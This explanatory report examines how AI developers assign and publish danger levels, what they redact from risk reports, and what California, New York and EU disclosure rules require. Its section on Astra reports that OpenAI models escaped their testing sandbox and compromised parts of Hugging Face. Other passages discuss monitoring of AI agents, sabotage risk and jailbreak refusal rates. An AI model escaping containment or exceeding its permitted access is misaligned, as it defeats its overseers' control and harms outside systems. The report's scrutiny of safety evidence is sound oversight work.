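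More than a year later, OpenAI was still using the High level in biology as a precaution, this time for a new model, Astra, on the basis of suggestive evidence. Astra exceeded OpenAI's indicative threshold on three of four laboratory-knowledge tests, but OpenAI thought two of those might have become too easy to be useful. On one multiple-choice test, Astra answered about 63% of the questions correctly, below the expert baseline of 80%, but it also refused to answer many questions. OpenAI counted the refusals as correct answers for a cautious upper estimate of 90%. The company said that further laboratory studies might still change its conclusion.

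Anthropic's findings on automated research also went from "below" to "above" the threshold after a period of growing doubt. In February 2026, Anthropic (2026) determined that Claude Opus 4.6 did not cross its research threshold at the time, but wrote that ruling this out was becoming harder and more subjective than it would like. It published a report on the risk of sabotage by the model rather than rely on that judgment alone.

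By November, Anthropic had apparently concluded that it had crossed the revised threshold. Techkoll's *Anthropic har aktiverat en del av sitt säkerhetsramverk inför börsintroduktionen* (2026), an AI-written article on a Swedish news site, relays a report that the company's stock-market filing had changed from "may imminently meet" to "has met" by November 10. This account is secondhand, but the change matters because the earlier wording was a forecast, while the new wording means that Anthropic's strictest conditions for outside review of its risk reports can apply.

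### Astra, from doubt to release

OpenAI's announcements about Astra are the clearest public example of a model moving from a cannot-rule-out finding to a confirmed crossing. They came shortly after a separate accident in July 2026. According to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026), OpenAI models escaped their *sandbox*, the isolated environment where the company was testing them, and compromised parts of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Astra was not involved, but OpenAI was already tightening its security when worrying results about Astra came in.

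OpenAI decided on the night of August 6 that it could not rule out Critical hacking ability, and told the public on August 7. A model meets that threshold if it can find unknown flaws in many well-protected, real-world critical systems and develop working attacks on them without human help. It also meets the threshold if it can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on well-protected targets when given only a general goal.

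The notice, OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), includes that definition but almost no evidence. OpenAI cited expert assessments and tests from the previous few days, but it gave no scores, didn't describe the tasks, and didn't specify which of the two conditions Astra might meet. The notice describes OpenAI's response in more detail. OpenAI paused internal work on Astra that didn't yet meet stricter security requirements, and began monitoring every use of the model as an agent, including in training and tests. It also planned to have government agencies and selected safety organizations test the model.

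A White House official told Axios that OpenAI had voluntarily informed the administration of its plan to delay Astra's release (*OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities*, 2026). At least some of the press coverage also distinguished doubt about the model's danger level from a confirmed level. Help Net Security's *OpenAI locks down Astra over potential critical cyber capabilities* explained that OpenAI had not yet classified the model as Critical.

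On August 18, OpenAI published a follow-up post, *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026). The company had paused reinforcement learning, a form of training that rewards successful behavior, for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. Its largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold, as were many smaller jobs that didn't meet the new security standard.

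OpenAI later explained that it began the two-week pause after the Hugging Face incident, to make its training systems more secure. The August 7 finding about Astra led to other restrictions, such as monitoring whenever the model used tools. Anyone using the length of the pause to judge how dangerous Astra was would therefore have been partly measuring OpenAI's response to the Hugging Face incident.

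The post gives details of the safeguards but no new results on Astra's hacking ability. OpenAI aimed to send an alert within 30 minutes after its monitoring system identified suspicious activity. For the most serious alerts, if staff couldn't establish within another 30 minutes that the alert was false, they were expected to pause the activity. The monitoring added roughly 20% to the computing cost of the work it covered. OpenAI also said it needed to extend its current framework. The year before, a critic had complained in *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* that the company hadn't yet worked out what to do about Critical models. OpenAI now had to settle much of this while such a model might already be in training.

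Anthropic saw no need for a similar pause. It told Axios that its own safeguards prevented the kinds of misaligned behavior that might require one.

On September 1, twenty-five days after the first notice, OpenAI designated Astra as Critical and published some of the evidence in *Path to Astra* (2026). Astra had a perfect score on ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can turn known software flaws into working attacks. OpenAI suspected that Astra had already seen some of those flaws in training, so it built a new test from 20 serious flaws made public more recently. On the new test, Astra did much better than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, and used two previously unknown flaws. In trials supervised by experts, it also found new flaws in a well-protected browser and operating system and turned them into working attacks.

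OpenAI didn't name the browser or the operating system, and was still reporting the two unknown flaws to the software's maintainers. It did report that Astra refused 91.5% of attempts to trick it into giving forbidden hacking help, compared with 59% for Sol. OpenAI had restarted its large training run on August 28. It said the safeguards were now good enough for release, but that only a small group of testers would get the advanced hacking functions at first. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* reported that OpenAI acknowledged these limits would also block some legitimate defensive work.

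On September 3, OpenAI released Astra and its system card, which has much more evidence and some important qualifications. In the browser trial, Astra worked for 29 hours before its first success. Experts then found that the browser version it had attacked lacked some of the normal protections, and Astra needed another 12 hours to adapt the attack to the official release. The attack on the operating system took up to 12 hours. The experts supervised for safety and checked the results, but could not give the model ideas.

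An outside company, Irregular, also tested Astra, which solved 86 of 226 challenges involving real software and hardware, compared with 34 for Sol. But Irregular saw no successful attacks on fully hardened targets, and Astra solved none of the seven hardest challenges. OpenAI's definition of Critical also refers to hardened targets, so the label depends partly on how much protection a target needs to count as hardened.

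OpenAI withheld product names, detailed configurations and how the attacks worked, because some systems might still be unpatched. It also published only a summary of its internal report on safeguards. Android Central's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Astra with hacking risks in check* reports that, at release, Astra could do defensive work such as checking code for security problems, but OpenAI blocked functions such as creating exploits. OpenAI planned to give vetted users access to more of the blocked functions later.

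The earliest notice thus had the least evidence. Publishing it then was reasonable, because it gave security teams 27 days to prepare before the release, and they would have lost most of that time if OpenAI had waited for the system card. The notice was less useful for deciding what to prepare, because teams could have brought forward their general patching but couldn't tell whether browsers, operating systems or something else needed the most attention.

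The system card also shows that two levels may not be equally well supported. OpenAI rates Astra as Critical in cybersecurity based on working attacks, and as High in biology as a precaution. Astra is below Critical in biology because it reached none of the indicative thresholds on four tests of biological design. It is also below High in self-improvement, where it solved 78% of a set of debugging problems from OpenAI's own research, which was under the threshold. Readers can't tell from a level alone whether OpenAI confirmed that the model crossed a threshold or assigned the level as a precaution.

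### Does the same word mean the same thing at different companies?

Developers can give models the same rating and make opposite decisions about them. OpenAI released a Critical model once it judged the safeguards sufficient, whereas Meta, under its framework, would stop developing a model it rates critical. OpenAI can also release a High model with safeguards, while Meta would keep one inside the company. Google DeepMind uses "critical" in the name of every main threshold, so reaching one doesn't imply that a model is at the top of a scale. Reaching one is probably closer to reaching High at OpenAI than to reaching Critical.

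A missing level can also mislead. Anthropic's Mythos Preview and OpenAI's Astra could both find and exploit unknown flaws in major browsers and operating systems. Anthropic has no hacking threshold, so Mythos Preview, which it withheld, has no official level for hacking. OpenAI gave Astra the highest possible rating and released it broadly with restrictions. Ranking the two models by their official levels would suggest a large difference in danger that the published evidence doesn't support.

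Developers also use different baselines. Meta's *Code World Model Preparedness Report* (2026) rates a small coding model as moderate after comparing it with three other models whose weights anyone can download. Meta's model solved 10 of 40 hacking exercises, and the others solved between 7 and 11. Meta concluded that releasing its model would not add to the risks already present. This is a sensible way to decide about one release, but if other developers put out much more dangerous models, Meta could release an equally dangerous one and still say that it had added little risk. Anthropic's baseline for biological uplift doesn't have this problem because it is fixed at 2023.

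Developers also differ in how hard they try to find a dangerous ability. Meta gave each model ten attempts at an exercise, using only basic tools, and limited each attempt to 15 minutes after finding that longer ones rarely helped. OpenAI let Astra work on a browser for more than a day with up to 64 copies assisting. Meta also didn't test whether retraining could make its model more dangerous, although anyone who downloads the weights can try, and it lists this as something to explore in future evaluations. Such a test may not have changed the result for a fairly weak model, but a "below the threshold" result is more convincing when the developer has looked harder for dangerous abilities.

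Companies mean different things by a pause. OpenAI's August pauses applied to training and internal use. *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026) reported that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced on November 30 that the company had paused the general release of new advanced models so that safety measures could keep up. A company can stop releasing models while it continues to train them, or stop training while it continues to release them.

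The definitions behind the labels are easier to compare than the labels. Meta's Cyber 2 outcome and the first part of OpenAI's Critical threshold both describe finding and exploiting unknown flaws in well-protected software without much human help. But OpenAI's definition concerns only what the model can do, while Meta's also requires the attack to work before defenders find and patch the flaw. If defenders got much faster at patching, a model could stop meeting Meta's definition while still meeting OpenAI's.

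## What do developers leave out, and what does the law let them leave out?

Developers mainly withhold evidence by writing a summary that leaves out the sensitive details, or by writing a full report and cutting passages before publishing it. Readers usually notice cuts because they leave visible gaps, but seldom notice what a summary omits.

OpenAI's system card for Astra mostly summarizes and leaves out details such as the names of the products the model attacked. In 2024, Anthropic likewise listed the types of security controls it planned without detailing how they would work. One type was decoys, including fake model weights, to catch intruders. (Weights are the numbers that make up a trained model, so anyone who steals them has the model.) Telling the public about decoys does little harm and may deter thieves, as long as nobody says which files are fake.

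### The industry's tiers for biological tests

The Frontier Model Forum, an industry group of leading AI developers, has proposed rules for what to leave out of reports on biological tests. Its brief, *Preliminary Reporting Tiers for AI-Bio Safety Evaluations*, sorts information into three tiers. Tier 1 is public. Tier 2 is for trusted networks, such as government agencies, trusted researchers and other developers. Tier 3 is for those responsible for preventing harm from the model, usually its developer and sometimes a government agency. The forum wants information to reach a wider tier only when there is high confidence that this won't create an information hazard or an attention hazard.

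| Tier | Item | What the forum recommends |
|---|---|---|
| 1: public | Research question | State it clearly, unless it would reveal a hazardous way to cause harm |
| 1 | Scientific domain | Name the field, and sometimes a subfield such as virology |
| 1 | General methods | Describe the type of test and give one example question, without hazardous details such as the name of a virus |
| 1 | Public benchmarks | Publish methods and results in full |
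| 1 | Participants | Describe their expertise in biology and their experience with the model |
| 1 | Models tested* | Name them, unless this would point people to an especially vulnerable model that isn't already public |
| 1 | Example tasks* | Publish only harmless ones |
| 1 | Method of analysis* | Explain it well enough for readers to assess the numbers, without specifying abilities useful for misuse |
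| 1 | Main findings* | Give scores and a general risk level, before and after safeguards |
| 1 | Limitations | Admit problems such as a small sample or doubts about whether the results generalize |
| 2: trusted networks | Full threat models* | Share detailed accounts of who could cause harm and how, but keep the most severe ones mostly private |
| 2 | Detailed methods | Share new techniques and sensitive materials; keep the detailed methods of uplift studies here or in Tier 3 |
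| 2 | Detailed interpretation* | Explain what the tests imply about real-world harm |
| 2 | Model enhancements* | Describe how testers got more ability out of the model, for example with extra tools or training |
| 3: private | Specific vulnerabilities* | Tell only those who need to know until there is a fix, or until a set period such as 12 months has passed |
| 3 | Training data | Keep private the data that made the model better at biology; a developer may say publicly that it excluded a subject such as virology |
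| 3 | Private datasets | Share only with developers, evaluators or national security officials who need them |

The asterisks mark items whose tier may change with the results. For example, if testing shows that a model has crossed a capability threshold, the forum says researchers may choose to publish little more than an overall risk level. When researchers conclude that a model lacks a dangerous ability, some experts want them to publish more than usual so outsiders can check the claim. Details of a test that found nothing dangerous are also less useful to attackers.

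Leaving out more detail when a model is more dangerous is sensible for each report by itself, but it means that the public gets the least evidence about the most dangerous models. Readers can also guess that a model is dangerous from what is missing, for example when a developer's biology section shrinks from twenty pages to two. Publishing the same items for every model would prevent this, but developers would then disclose less about harmless models.

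The brief doesn't discuss cannot-rule-out findings, which fall between the two cases. Readers especially need to see the methods behind such a finding, since it may only reflect a weak test. But the model may also be dangerous, which is a reason for the developer to withhold the methods.

The experts disagreed most visibly about model enhancements. Many wanted developers to disclose them publicly, but there was too little consensus to put them in Tier 1. As a compromise, the forum suggests publishing the number of hours testers spent, or the general principle behind an enhancement, such as giving the model tools, which would still show readers how hard the testers had looked.

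The forum uses the tiers to protect proprietary tests and training data as well as safety, and it lets evaluators decide where most results belong. Readers therefore can't be sure whether missing information was withheld to prevent misuse or to keep it from competitors.

### Redactions in Anthropic's risk reports

Anthropic's risk reports are useful for studying redaction because they are long and the company marks its cuts. Anthropic (2025) said it removed some text from a pilot report because publishing it would directly increase the risk of misuse. It said the rest was commercially sensitive, and that the public benefit of publishing it didn't justify the damage to the company.

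In February 2026, Anthropic's *Sabotage Risk Report* for Claude Opus 4.6 gave nearly the same reasons. METR (2026) counted five redactions in it, each with a footnote. Developers usually defend secrecy about dangerous models by citing misuse, but four of these redactions were for a commercial reason, "intellectual property protection". The count doesn't show how long or important the missing passages were.

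Anthropic's current policy has a longer list of reasons for redaction. The company may redact material to comply with the law or a contract, or to protect intellectual property, public safety or someone's privacy, and the list is not exhaustive. Anthropic promises to disclose every redaction and aims to justify each one briefly, though it warns that many of the justifications will be "very high-level".

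A developer can disclose a redaction while revealing little about what it removed. The table of contents in Anthropic's *Risk Report* (February 2026) lists one whole appendix only as "[Appendix redacted]". Readers might guess its subject from the neighboring appendices, which cover safeguards and the protection of model weights. The public version still runs to about 100 pages, with arguments and a rating for each main risk. For example, Anthropic rated the risk from novel chemical and biological weapons as "low risk, but with substantial uncertainty" and the risk from automated research as "very low".

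By August, the company was also withholding some information about its own monitoring. According to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a post on the personal blog rud.is, the public version of the company's report acknowledges gaps in the monitoring of AI agents but omits the specific weaknesses to keep them out of search indexes and training data. The unusual mention of training data suggests that Anthropic was worried about what future AI models, as well as people, might learn from the report. The post calls the decision reasonable but still counts it as a gap in transparency.

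Another redaction in the August report removed an entire incident. Anthropic had a Claude model review part of the report, and published the review. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, the review rated this incident among the most informative about whether Anthropic's models behave as intended (their alignment). The review argued that Anthropic could have published an abstracted version, and that "the public record is poorer for its absence". Anthropic called the criticisms fair.

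A Claude model is hardly an independent reviewer of Anthropic, as it acknowledged in its review. Its praise would be weak evidence, but a specific criticism is more useful, and this one identifies an option that developers can easily overlook. Instead of publishing an incident in full or removing it, a developer can describe roughly what went wrong, how serious it was and what the developer has changed since, which would be enough for many readers.

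A summary can also mislead when the developer has redacted nothing. Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (2026) for Mythos Preview came out on April 7. Three days later, the company clarified that its red-teaming (simulated attacks meant to find weaknesses) had covered one key component of a monitoring system, not the full system. Outsiders would have had difficulty finding this out on their own. Redaction marks wouldn't have helped, because Anthropic hadn't written the qualification at all.

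Under Anthropic's policy, a report is "significantly redacted" if the public version leaves out so much important information that readers can't meaningfully assess whether they agree with its conclusions. The policy requires an outside review if such a report also covers a model that has crossed the threshold for automated research. The chief executive, the officer responsible for the policy, the board, and the trust that helps oversee the company can each decide that a report meets the definition. All four are part of Anthropic's own governance, though at least 200 employees also see the unredacted report and can object.

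### Nuclear tests

When a model is tested for nuclear risks, the developer may not see the full results either. Anthropic said in its May 2025 system card for Claude Opus 4 that it didn't run its own tests for nuclear and radiological risks. The National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), the agency in charge of the US nuclear stockpile, had been evaluating Anthropic's models under a partnership that began in February 2024. To protect nuclear secrets, the NNSA gave the company only general metrics and guidance, which helped Anthropic design safeguards. Anthropic didn't publish the results.

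The government has to do much of the testing itself because the people who can best judge the danger of an answer about nuclear weapons work with classified information. They can't explain their judgment to a private company without revealing some of it.

But the public isn't told even a danger level, only that tests took place and that they influenced the safeguards. This is close to the kind of bare statement that Charnock and colleagues warned could create a false sense of security. None of the four thresholds in Anthropic's current policy covers nuclear weapons, so there is also no published level to compare a model against. The NNSA could presumably keep all its test questions secret and still say whether a model gives a non-expert significant help.

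### Announcing a flaw before explaining it

People in software security have long announced problems first and explained them later. Normally, whoever finds a flaw tells the software's maintainer privately and publishes the details once there is a fix or a deadline has passed. Project Zero, a Google team that looks for flaws in widely used software, gives maintainers 90 days to fix a flaw. If they meet the deadline, the team generally waits another 30 days so that users can install the fix.

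In July 2025, Project Zero began a trial of telling the public much sooner, within about a week of reporting a flaw. Its notice names the maintainer and the affected product, and says when the flaw was reported and when the 90 days end. It leaves out technical details and anything else the team thinks would substantially help someone find the flaw. The main aim is to alert companies that build the affected software into their own products. These companies and their customers may still be running the old code after the maintainer has a fix ready.

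How much such a notice helps an attacker depends on the program it names. Everyone assumes that major browsers contain unknown flaws, so a notice about a major browser reveals very little. A notice about a small program that few people have examined reveals more, because an attacker might be able to search all of it.

In April 2026, Anthropic followed the general practice of staged disclosure for the flaws that Mythos Preview had found, using hash commitments for many of the unpatched ones. A hash doesn't by itself name the affected product, so it reveals less than a Project Zero notice does. The extra caution was probably justified, because there were thousands of serious flaws, and a list of every affected product might have been quite useful to an attacker deciding where to look.

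Staged disclosure works well for software because the details only need to stay secret temporarily. The maintainer patches the flaw, users install the patch, and the details gradually become less useful to attackers. Project Zero can therefore promise a publication date. A developer can similarly patch a weakness in its model's safeguards, and the Frontier Model Forum seems to have had this in mind when it suggested a 12-month limit. But no patch makes a dangerous biological method harmless, and a transcript that contains one may stay hazardous indefinitely. Developers who publish a danger level rarely say when readers will see the evidence for it, and there may never be a suitable time to release some of that evidence.

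### The law in California

California's SB 53 is the main American law on these disclosures now in force. The governor signed it on September 29, 2025, and it took effect on January 1, 2026. It applies to developers of *frontier models*, which it defines as general-purpose models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. A dangerous model trained with less computing power would fall outside this definition. The strictest duties apply only to developers with annual revenue above $500 million.

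The law covers *catastrophic risk*, meaning a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. A large developer must publish a framework that explains how it assesses and manages such risks, including the thresholds it uses. When it releases a new frontier model, it must also publish summaries of its risk assessments, their results and the extent to which outside evaluators took part. The developer can include these summaries in a system card.

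The statute, as reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), an entry in an archive of AI laws, allows a developer to make redactions that are necessary to protect:

- its trade secrets;
- its cybersecurity;
- public safety;
- the national security of the United States.

A developer may also redact whatever another state or federal law requires it to withhold. Anthropic's own list of reasons for redacting is broader, since it includes contracts with third parties and isn't exhaustive. A confidentiality clause in a contract would not justify a redaction under SB 53 unless the information also fell under one of that law's grounds.

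A developer that redacts information must describe the character of the redaction and justify it in the published version, as far as possible without revealing what the redaction protects. The developer must also keep the unredacted information for five years.

These duties are weaker than they look because the law requires only summaries of the risk assessments. A developer that writes a short summary and leaves out nearly all the evidence doesn't have to justify the omission, because it hasn't redacted anything. A developer that publishes a full report with five redactions has to explain all five, at least if it uses that report to comply with the law.

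SB 53 offers some protection against a summary that is too selective. It prohibits materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, unless the developer made them in good faith and they were reasonable at the time. It also protects certain employees who tell the authorities about a violation or a specific and substantial danger. Employees who have read both versions of a report are probably the most likely to notice that the public one is misleading.

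California's government gets some information that the public doesn't. Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule it chooses, a large developer must send the Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from its internal use of frontier models. The office must restrict access to staff with a specific need to know, and the reports are exempt from the state's public records law. These reports are a useful way for the state to learn about dangers from unreleased models. But the office, like the public, gets a summary, and the law doesn't require the developer to attach the evidence.

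Developers must also report *critical safety incidents*, such as a loss of control over a model that injures someone, within 15 days. If there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they have 24 hours to tell an appropriate authority. These reports are exempt from the records law too. From 2027, the office will publish anonymized and aggregated information about incidents in an annual report, so readers may not learn which developer was involved.

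### New York and the European Union

New York's RAISE Act doesn't take effect until January 1, 2027. The governor signed it on December 19, 2025, and signed an amended version on March 27, 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, an alert from the law firm Wiley. In December 2025, the White House also issued an executive order intended to curb state AI laws, but an executive order can't repeal a state law.

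The New York State Senate's text of the *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* has almost the same redaction clause as SB 53, with the same permitted grounds, duty to justify and five-year period. The laws differ more elsewhere. New York requires a framework to describe "in detail" how a developer handles risks, while California requires it to describe how the developer "approaches" them. Under the New York law, developers will have to report critical safety incidents within 72 hours, compared with 15 days in California. They will also send confidential summaries about internal use to a new office in the Department of Financial Services every three months, or on another schedule the office agrees to. The attorney general can seek up to $1 million for a first violation and up to $3 million for each later one.

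According to Skadden's *New York Enacts AI Transparency Law* (2026), the version signed in December would have required developers to keep an unredacted copy of their safety protocol for as long as the model was deployed, plus five years. Developers would also have had to send a version, with permitted redactions, to the attorney general and the state's homeland security agency. Under the amended act, by contrast, a developer whose model stays in use for six years could presumably delete the unredacted originals while people are still using the model.

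In the European Union, developers can follow a voluntary code of practice to show that they comply with the AI Act. Under the code's July 2025 safety and security chapter, a developer gives a full report on each of its riskiest models to the AI Office, a part of the European Commission. The developer removes text from this report only where national security law requires it. The public gets a summary with high-level descriptions of the results and the safeguards. The developer may leave out of the summary anything that would undermine the safeguards or reveal sensitive commercial information.

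The European public may be no better informed than the Californian public, because the code requires the summaries only as far as they are needed to assess or reduce the risks, and not for models similarly safe to ones already assessed. The important difference is that a European regulator receives nearly everything without having to ask. The underlying duties have applied since August 2025, and the Commission's power to enforce them was due to begin in August 2026. Most large American developers signed the code, but Meta refused.

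### Can trade secrets hide safety information?

The main objection to these redaction rules is that they protect trade secrets even when the public needs the information. *New AI Transparency Rules Have a Trade Secrets Problem* (Hattingh, 2025) examined bills in California, New York, Illinois and Michigan shortly before California's became law. Hattingh agrees that AI companies have valuable secrets that deserve protection, but objects that the bills always put secrecy first when it conflicts with safety.

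Almost any information can be a trade secret if a company keeps it confidential and it is commercially valuable because competitors don't have it. That could include training data, a failed experiment or a testing procedure. Hattingh notes that even the fact that a developer has achieved a particular capability might qualify. If so, a company could try to redact the fact that its model has crossed a threshold, which is what a status signal is meant to make public. Doing so would risk breaking the rule against misleading statements, and no court seems to have considered the question.

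Hattingh distinguishes honest redactions from opportunistic ones. If a developer invents a much better way of testing for dangerous abilities, and a competitor could copy it after learning only the basic premise, the developer could lawfully redact the whole procedure, and readers would have no way to judge the result. An opportunistic company might call information a trade secret because disclosing it would be embarrassing. Usually only a court can settle whether the information is a trade secret, so the company's claim stands until somebody sues.

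He proposes that developers should not be able to redact a trade secret if the public needs it to be reasonably informed about catastrophic risks or how the developer manages them. Developers could still withhold it if publishing it would endanger public safety. He also proposes letting the state contest redactions. The developer would submit its claims to the attorney general, who could challenge them after giving the developer a chance to respond and to suggest another way of disclosing the information. American rules on hazardous chemicals already let the government challenge such claims, and members of the public can ask it to do so.

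Neither proposal appears in the redaction clauses that California and New York adopted. Hattingh had also noted that every bill except California's let officials request unredacted documents, but the amended New York clause no longer mentions such requests. CalMatters' *SB 53* (2025), a record of the bill's versions, shows that California dropped another possible check, a requirement for annual independent audits from 2030 with a summary for the attorney general. The attorney general could presumably still demand the unredacted documents in a lawsuit, but only after someone suspected a violation.

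Anthropic's description of its own practice is the closest the companies come to a reply. Anthropic says it aims to minimize redactions, and its reports say it removes commercially sensitive text only when the public benefit wouldn't justify publishing it, which is close to Hattingh's public-interest test. It has also let outsiders read the redacted passages, and METR thought the four redactions marked as intellectual property were appropriately labeled. Some commercial secrecy may also serve safety, since publishing an efficient training method could help a less careful developer catch up.

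That is a decent defense of Anthropic's redactions so far, but not of the legal rule. The company applies the test to itself and can change it whenever it revises its policy. A less open developer can follow the same law without applying any such test or showing anyone the missing text.

Disputes over what developers withhold also extend beyond trade secrets. In a 2026 letter to Anthropic, the Office of Rep. Casar, a Texas Democrat, complained about the company's assurance that its normal safeguards would have prevented the behavior seen in three incidents. The letter argued that nobody outside Anthropic could evaluate this while the company withheld the logs. Anthropic had also mentioned follow-up experiments without giving their results. SB 53 wouldn't settle this dispute, because it doesn't require developers to publish logs or experimental results of this kind.

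Hattingh argues that the longer AI developers have an unqualified right to redact trade secrets, the easier it will be for them to challenge a stricter law by saying they reasonably expected secrecy. Under the US Constitution, the government can't take private property for public use without compensation, and trade secrets can count as property. In *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto*, the Supreme Court held that a federal agency couldn't publish pesticide data that Monsanto had submitted under a promise of secrecy, but could publish data the company submitted later, when no such promise applied. In 2002, a federal appeals court went further and struck down a state law on disclosing tobacco ingredients. Nobody had explicitly promised the tobacco companies secrecy, but the court thought they could reasonably expect it because the law had traditionally let them keep their ingredients secret.

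## How well do published levels match the evidence behind them?

A developer can be honest, withhold nothing and still publish the wrong danger level. To assign a level, it has to choose a test, draw out the model's full ability, compare the score with a meaningful baseline, and judge what the result implies about real harm. A mistake at any of these steps can lead to the wrong level, and readers who see only the level can't detect the mistake.

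### From a score to a level

The format of a test can hide an improvement. In April 2025, OpenAI reported that its o3 model scored 59% on virology troubleshooting questions when it had to pick one correct answer from a list, the same as the older o1. SecureBio, the organization behind the test, later recommended a harder version in which the model must pick every correct answer. On that version, o3 scored 44% and o1 scored 35%, as Reed, McCaslin and Righetti (2025) point out in *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* The easier version may no longer distinguish between strong models.

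Short tests also give imprecise scores. *What information should AI evaluators share?*, a blog post from Canada's innovation ministry (ISED), gives the example of a model that answers 83 of 100 questions correctly, which gives a 95% confidence interval of 74% to 89%. If the developer's threshold were 80%, the model's true score could be on either side of it. Anthropic's private test of bioweapons knowledge for Claude Opus 4 had only 33 questions. If a model got half of them right, the interval would run from about one-third to two-thirds.

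*Elicitation* means drawing out a model's full ability. It can fail for mundane reasons that a determined user could fix, such as a missing tool or a model that stops early. *AI companies’ eval reports mostly don’t support their claims* (Stein-Perlman, 2025) gives several examples. When other researchers repeated some of Meta's hacking tests with better elicitation, the success rate on one set rose from 5% to 100%. Google DeepMind's score on an AI research test rose from about 0.15 to about 0.72 when the company recalculated it to allow several attempts.

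Extra attempts matter this much because small chances accumulate. A model that succeeds on 10% of independent attempts has a 1 − 0.9¹⁰ ≈ 65% chance of succeeding at least once in ten. The 65% figure better represents the danger when an attacker can easily recognize a success, and the 10% figure when they can't. Someone breaking into a network finds out quickly which attempt worked, but someone with ten laboratory plans, nine of them wrong, may need months to find the good one.

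Even a precise score means little without a relevant comparison. Google DeepMind compared Gemini 2.5 Pro only with earlier Gemini models, which showed that it had improved but not whether it was dangerous. When Reed and colleagues added published scores for human experts, Gemini beat the experts on three of six tests and plausibly matched them on the other three. One of the six comparisons was uneven because the experts had taken a harder version of the test.

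The last step is to decide what the score implies. *STREAM (ChemBio)*, the August 2025 reporting standard, gives an invented example in which a developer tells an outside party in advance how it will interpret the results. A score below 60%, which is what a novice would get, is strong evidence that the model lacks expert-level troubleshooting ability. A score of 60% or more is only minor evidence that the model has the ability, and more testing is needed. This commitment makes it harder for the developer to change the threshold after a worrying result.

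### Scoring the reports

STREAM covers chemical and biological tests that give models a fixed set of questions or tasks. It drew on consultations with 23 experts and has 28 criteria in six groups: relevance to a threat, how the test was built and graded, elicitation, the model's performance, the baseline, and the interpretation of the results. A report earns one point for fully satisfying a criterion, half a point for giving only the required minimum, and otherwise nothing. For example, a report earns half a point for giving a confidence interval and can earn the full point by also disclosing how many times the developer ran the test.

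A high total score can be misleading. A report could score 27 out of 28 and omit only the account of elicitation, leaving readers unable to tell whether the test showed the model's full capability. By the paper's own standard, a report is sufficient for independent scrutiny only if it meets every criterion. The score also covers only the reporting, so a developer can get full marks for clearly describing a bad test.

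A developer doesn't lose points for withholding hazardous details if it includes an attestation. It must still publish a sample question for each test, but can black out most of it. The standard's own sample omits the pathogen's name and more than 1,000 words of the answer, but readers can still see the kind of task and that its difficulty is about average for the test.

Reed and colleagues, two of whom had helped lead the work on STREAM, applied it to three reports from spring 2025, on OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude 4 and Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Pro. Some of the 28 criteria are alternatives, so the final count covered 23. Eight of these were fully satisfied by at least one report, and another eight were partly satisfied by at least one. For any single test, though, a report usually satisfied far fewer. OpenAI's report at least partly satisfied 11 of 20 applicable criteria for one test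 and 8 of 22 for another. The best results for a single test were 11 of 23 in Anthropic's report and 5 of 19 in Google DeepMind's.

No report met any of the remaining seven criteria, even partly. None of the reports gave a sample question, a full account of elicitation, or the results that would have led to a different conclusion. Developers may have good reasons to keep some questions and elicitation methods private, but disclosing the score that would have changed their conclusion, such as 80%, seems less likely to help an attacker.

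These were among the most detailed reports of their time, and some other companies had published too little to score. All three also predate the standard. Nobody appears to have published STREAM scores for a 2026 report, although Reed and colleagues had the impression that reports were becoming more detailed.

### Results with and without safeguards

A developer can test a model without its safeguards to find out what it can do, or with them to find out what users can get from it. In *AI Companies Should Report Pre- and Post-Mitigation Safety Evaluations*, Bowen, Dombrowski and colleagues (2025) reviewed six companies and argued that the companies should do both.

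OpenAI did best, because its report on o1 compared the model with and without safeguards. Anthropic tested a "low-refusal" version of its models, but it didn't say how often that version refused and gave no results with the safeguards on. Google tested Gemini 1.5 only with safeguards, even though its cloud service let customers retrain the model in ways that could remove them. Meta reported in one sentence that it hadn't detected meaningful uplift from Llama 3.1, and didn't specify which version it tested. Alibaba published a cursory test of how often its model complied with harmful requests, and DeepSeek published no safety tests for DeepSeek-V3.

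From this, Bowen and colleagues identified three gaps. Companies rarely tested both versions, they didn't use standard methods, and they often reported results too vaguely to inform policy. The first gap matters most for danger levels, because the two tests can give four combinations of results with different implications:

| Without safeguards | With safeguards | What Bowen and colleagues conclude |
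|---|---|---|
| No dangerous ability found | Refuses dangerous requests | Probably safe to offer online or for download |
| No dangerous ability found | Often complies | May be safe to release, but the developer needs better safeguards for future models |
| Dangerous ability | Refuses dangerous requests | May be safe to offer online with restrictions, but the developer must protect the weights |
| Dangerous ability | Often complies | Needs stronger safeguards before any release |

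A combined level can hide these differences. A harmless model that complies with every request and a dangerous model with excellent safeguards could both be rated "low risk". Thieves who stole the harmless model's weights would gain little ability to hurt anyone, but theft of the dangerous model's weights could be a disaster. A level for ability alone hides the state of the safeguards, since it stays the same when they fail. OpenAI's "Critical" describes what Astra can do, while Anthropic's "very low" describes the risk that remains after safeguards, so readers can't put the two on one scale.

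Testing a model without safeguards is difficult because developers often train models to refuse certain requests. Meta tested one set of models "without guardrails", and they still refused some requests.

Bowen and colleagues also found that outside evaluators mostly tested models with the safeguards on, possibly because they had no access to other versions. Access has improved in at least one case. For SecureBio's *GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report*, OpenAI switched off the filters that block hazardous biology questions, though the model presumably kept any refusals it had learned in training.

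Results with safeguards are still difficult to compare. According to GovAI's *Towards a Common Standard for Evaluating Frontier AI Safeguards Against Biological Misuse*, there is no agreed way to judge whether safeguards against biological misuse work or to compare them across models. A 90% refusal rate at one company might reflect better safeguards than a 95% rate at another, if the first company tried harder to trick its model.

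### Do the reports support their conclusions?

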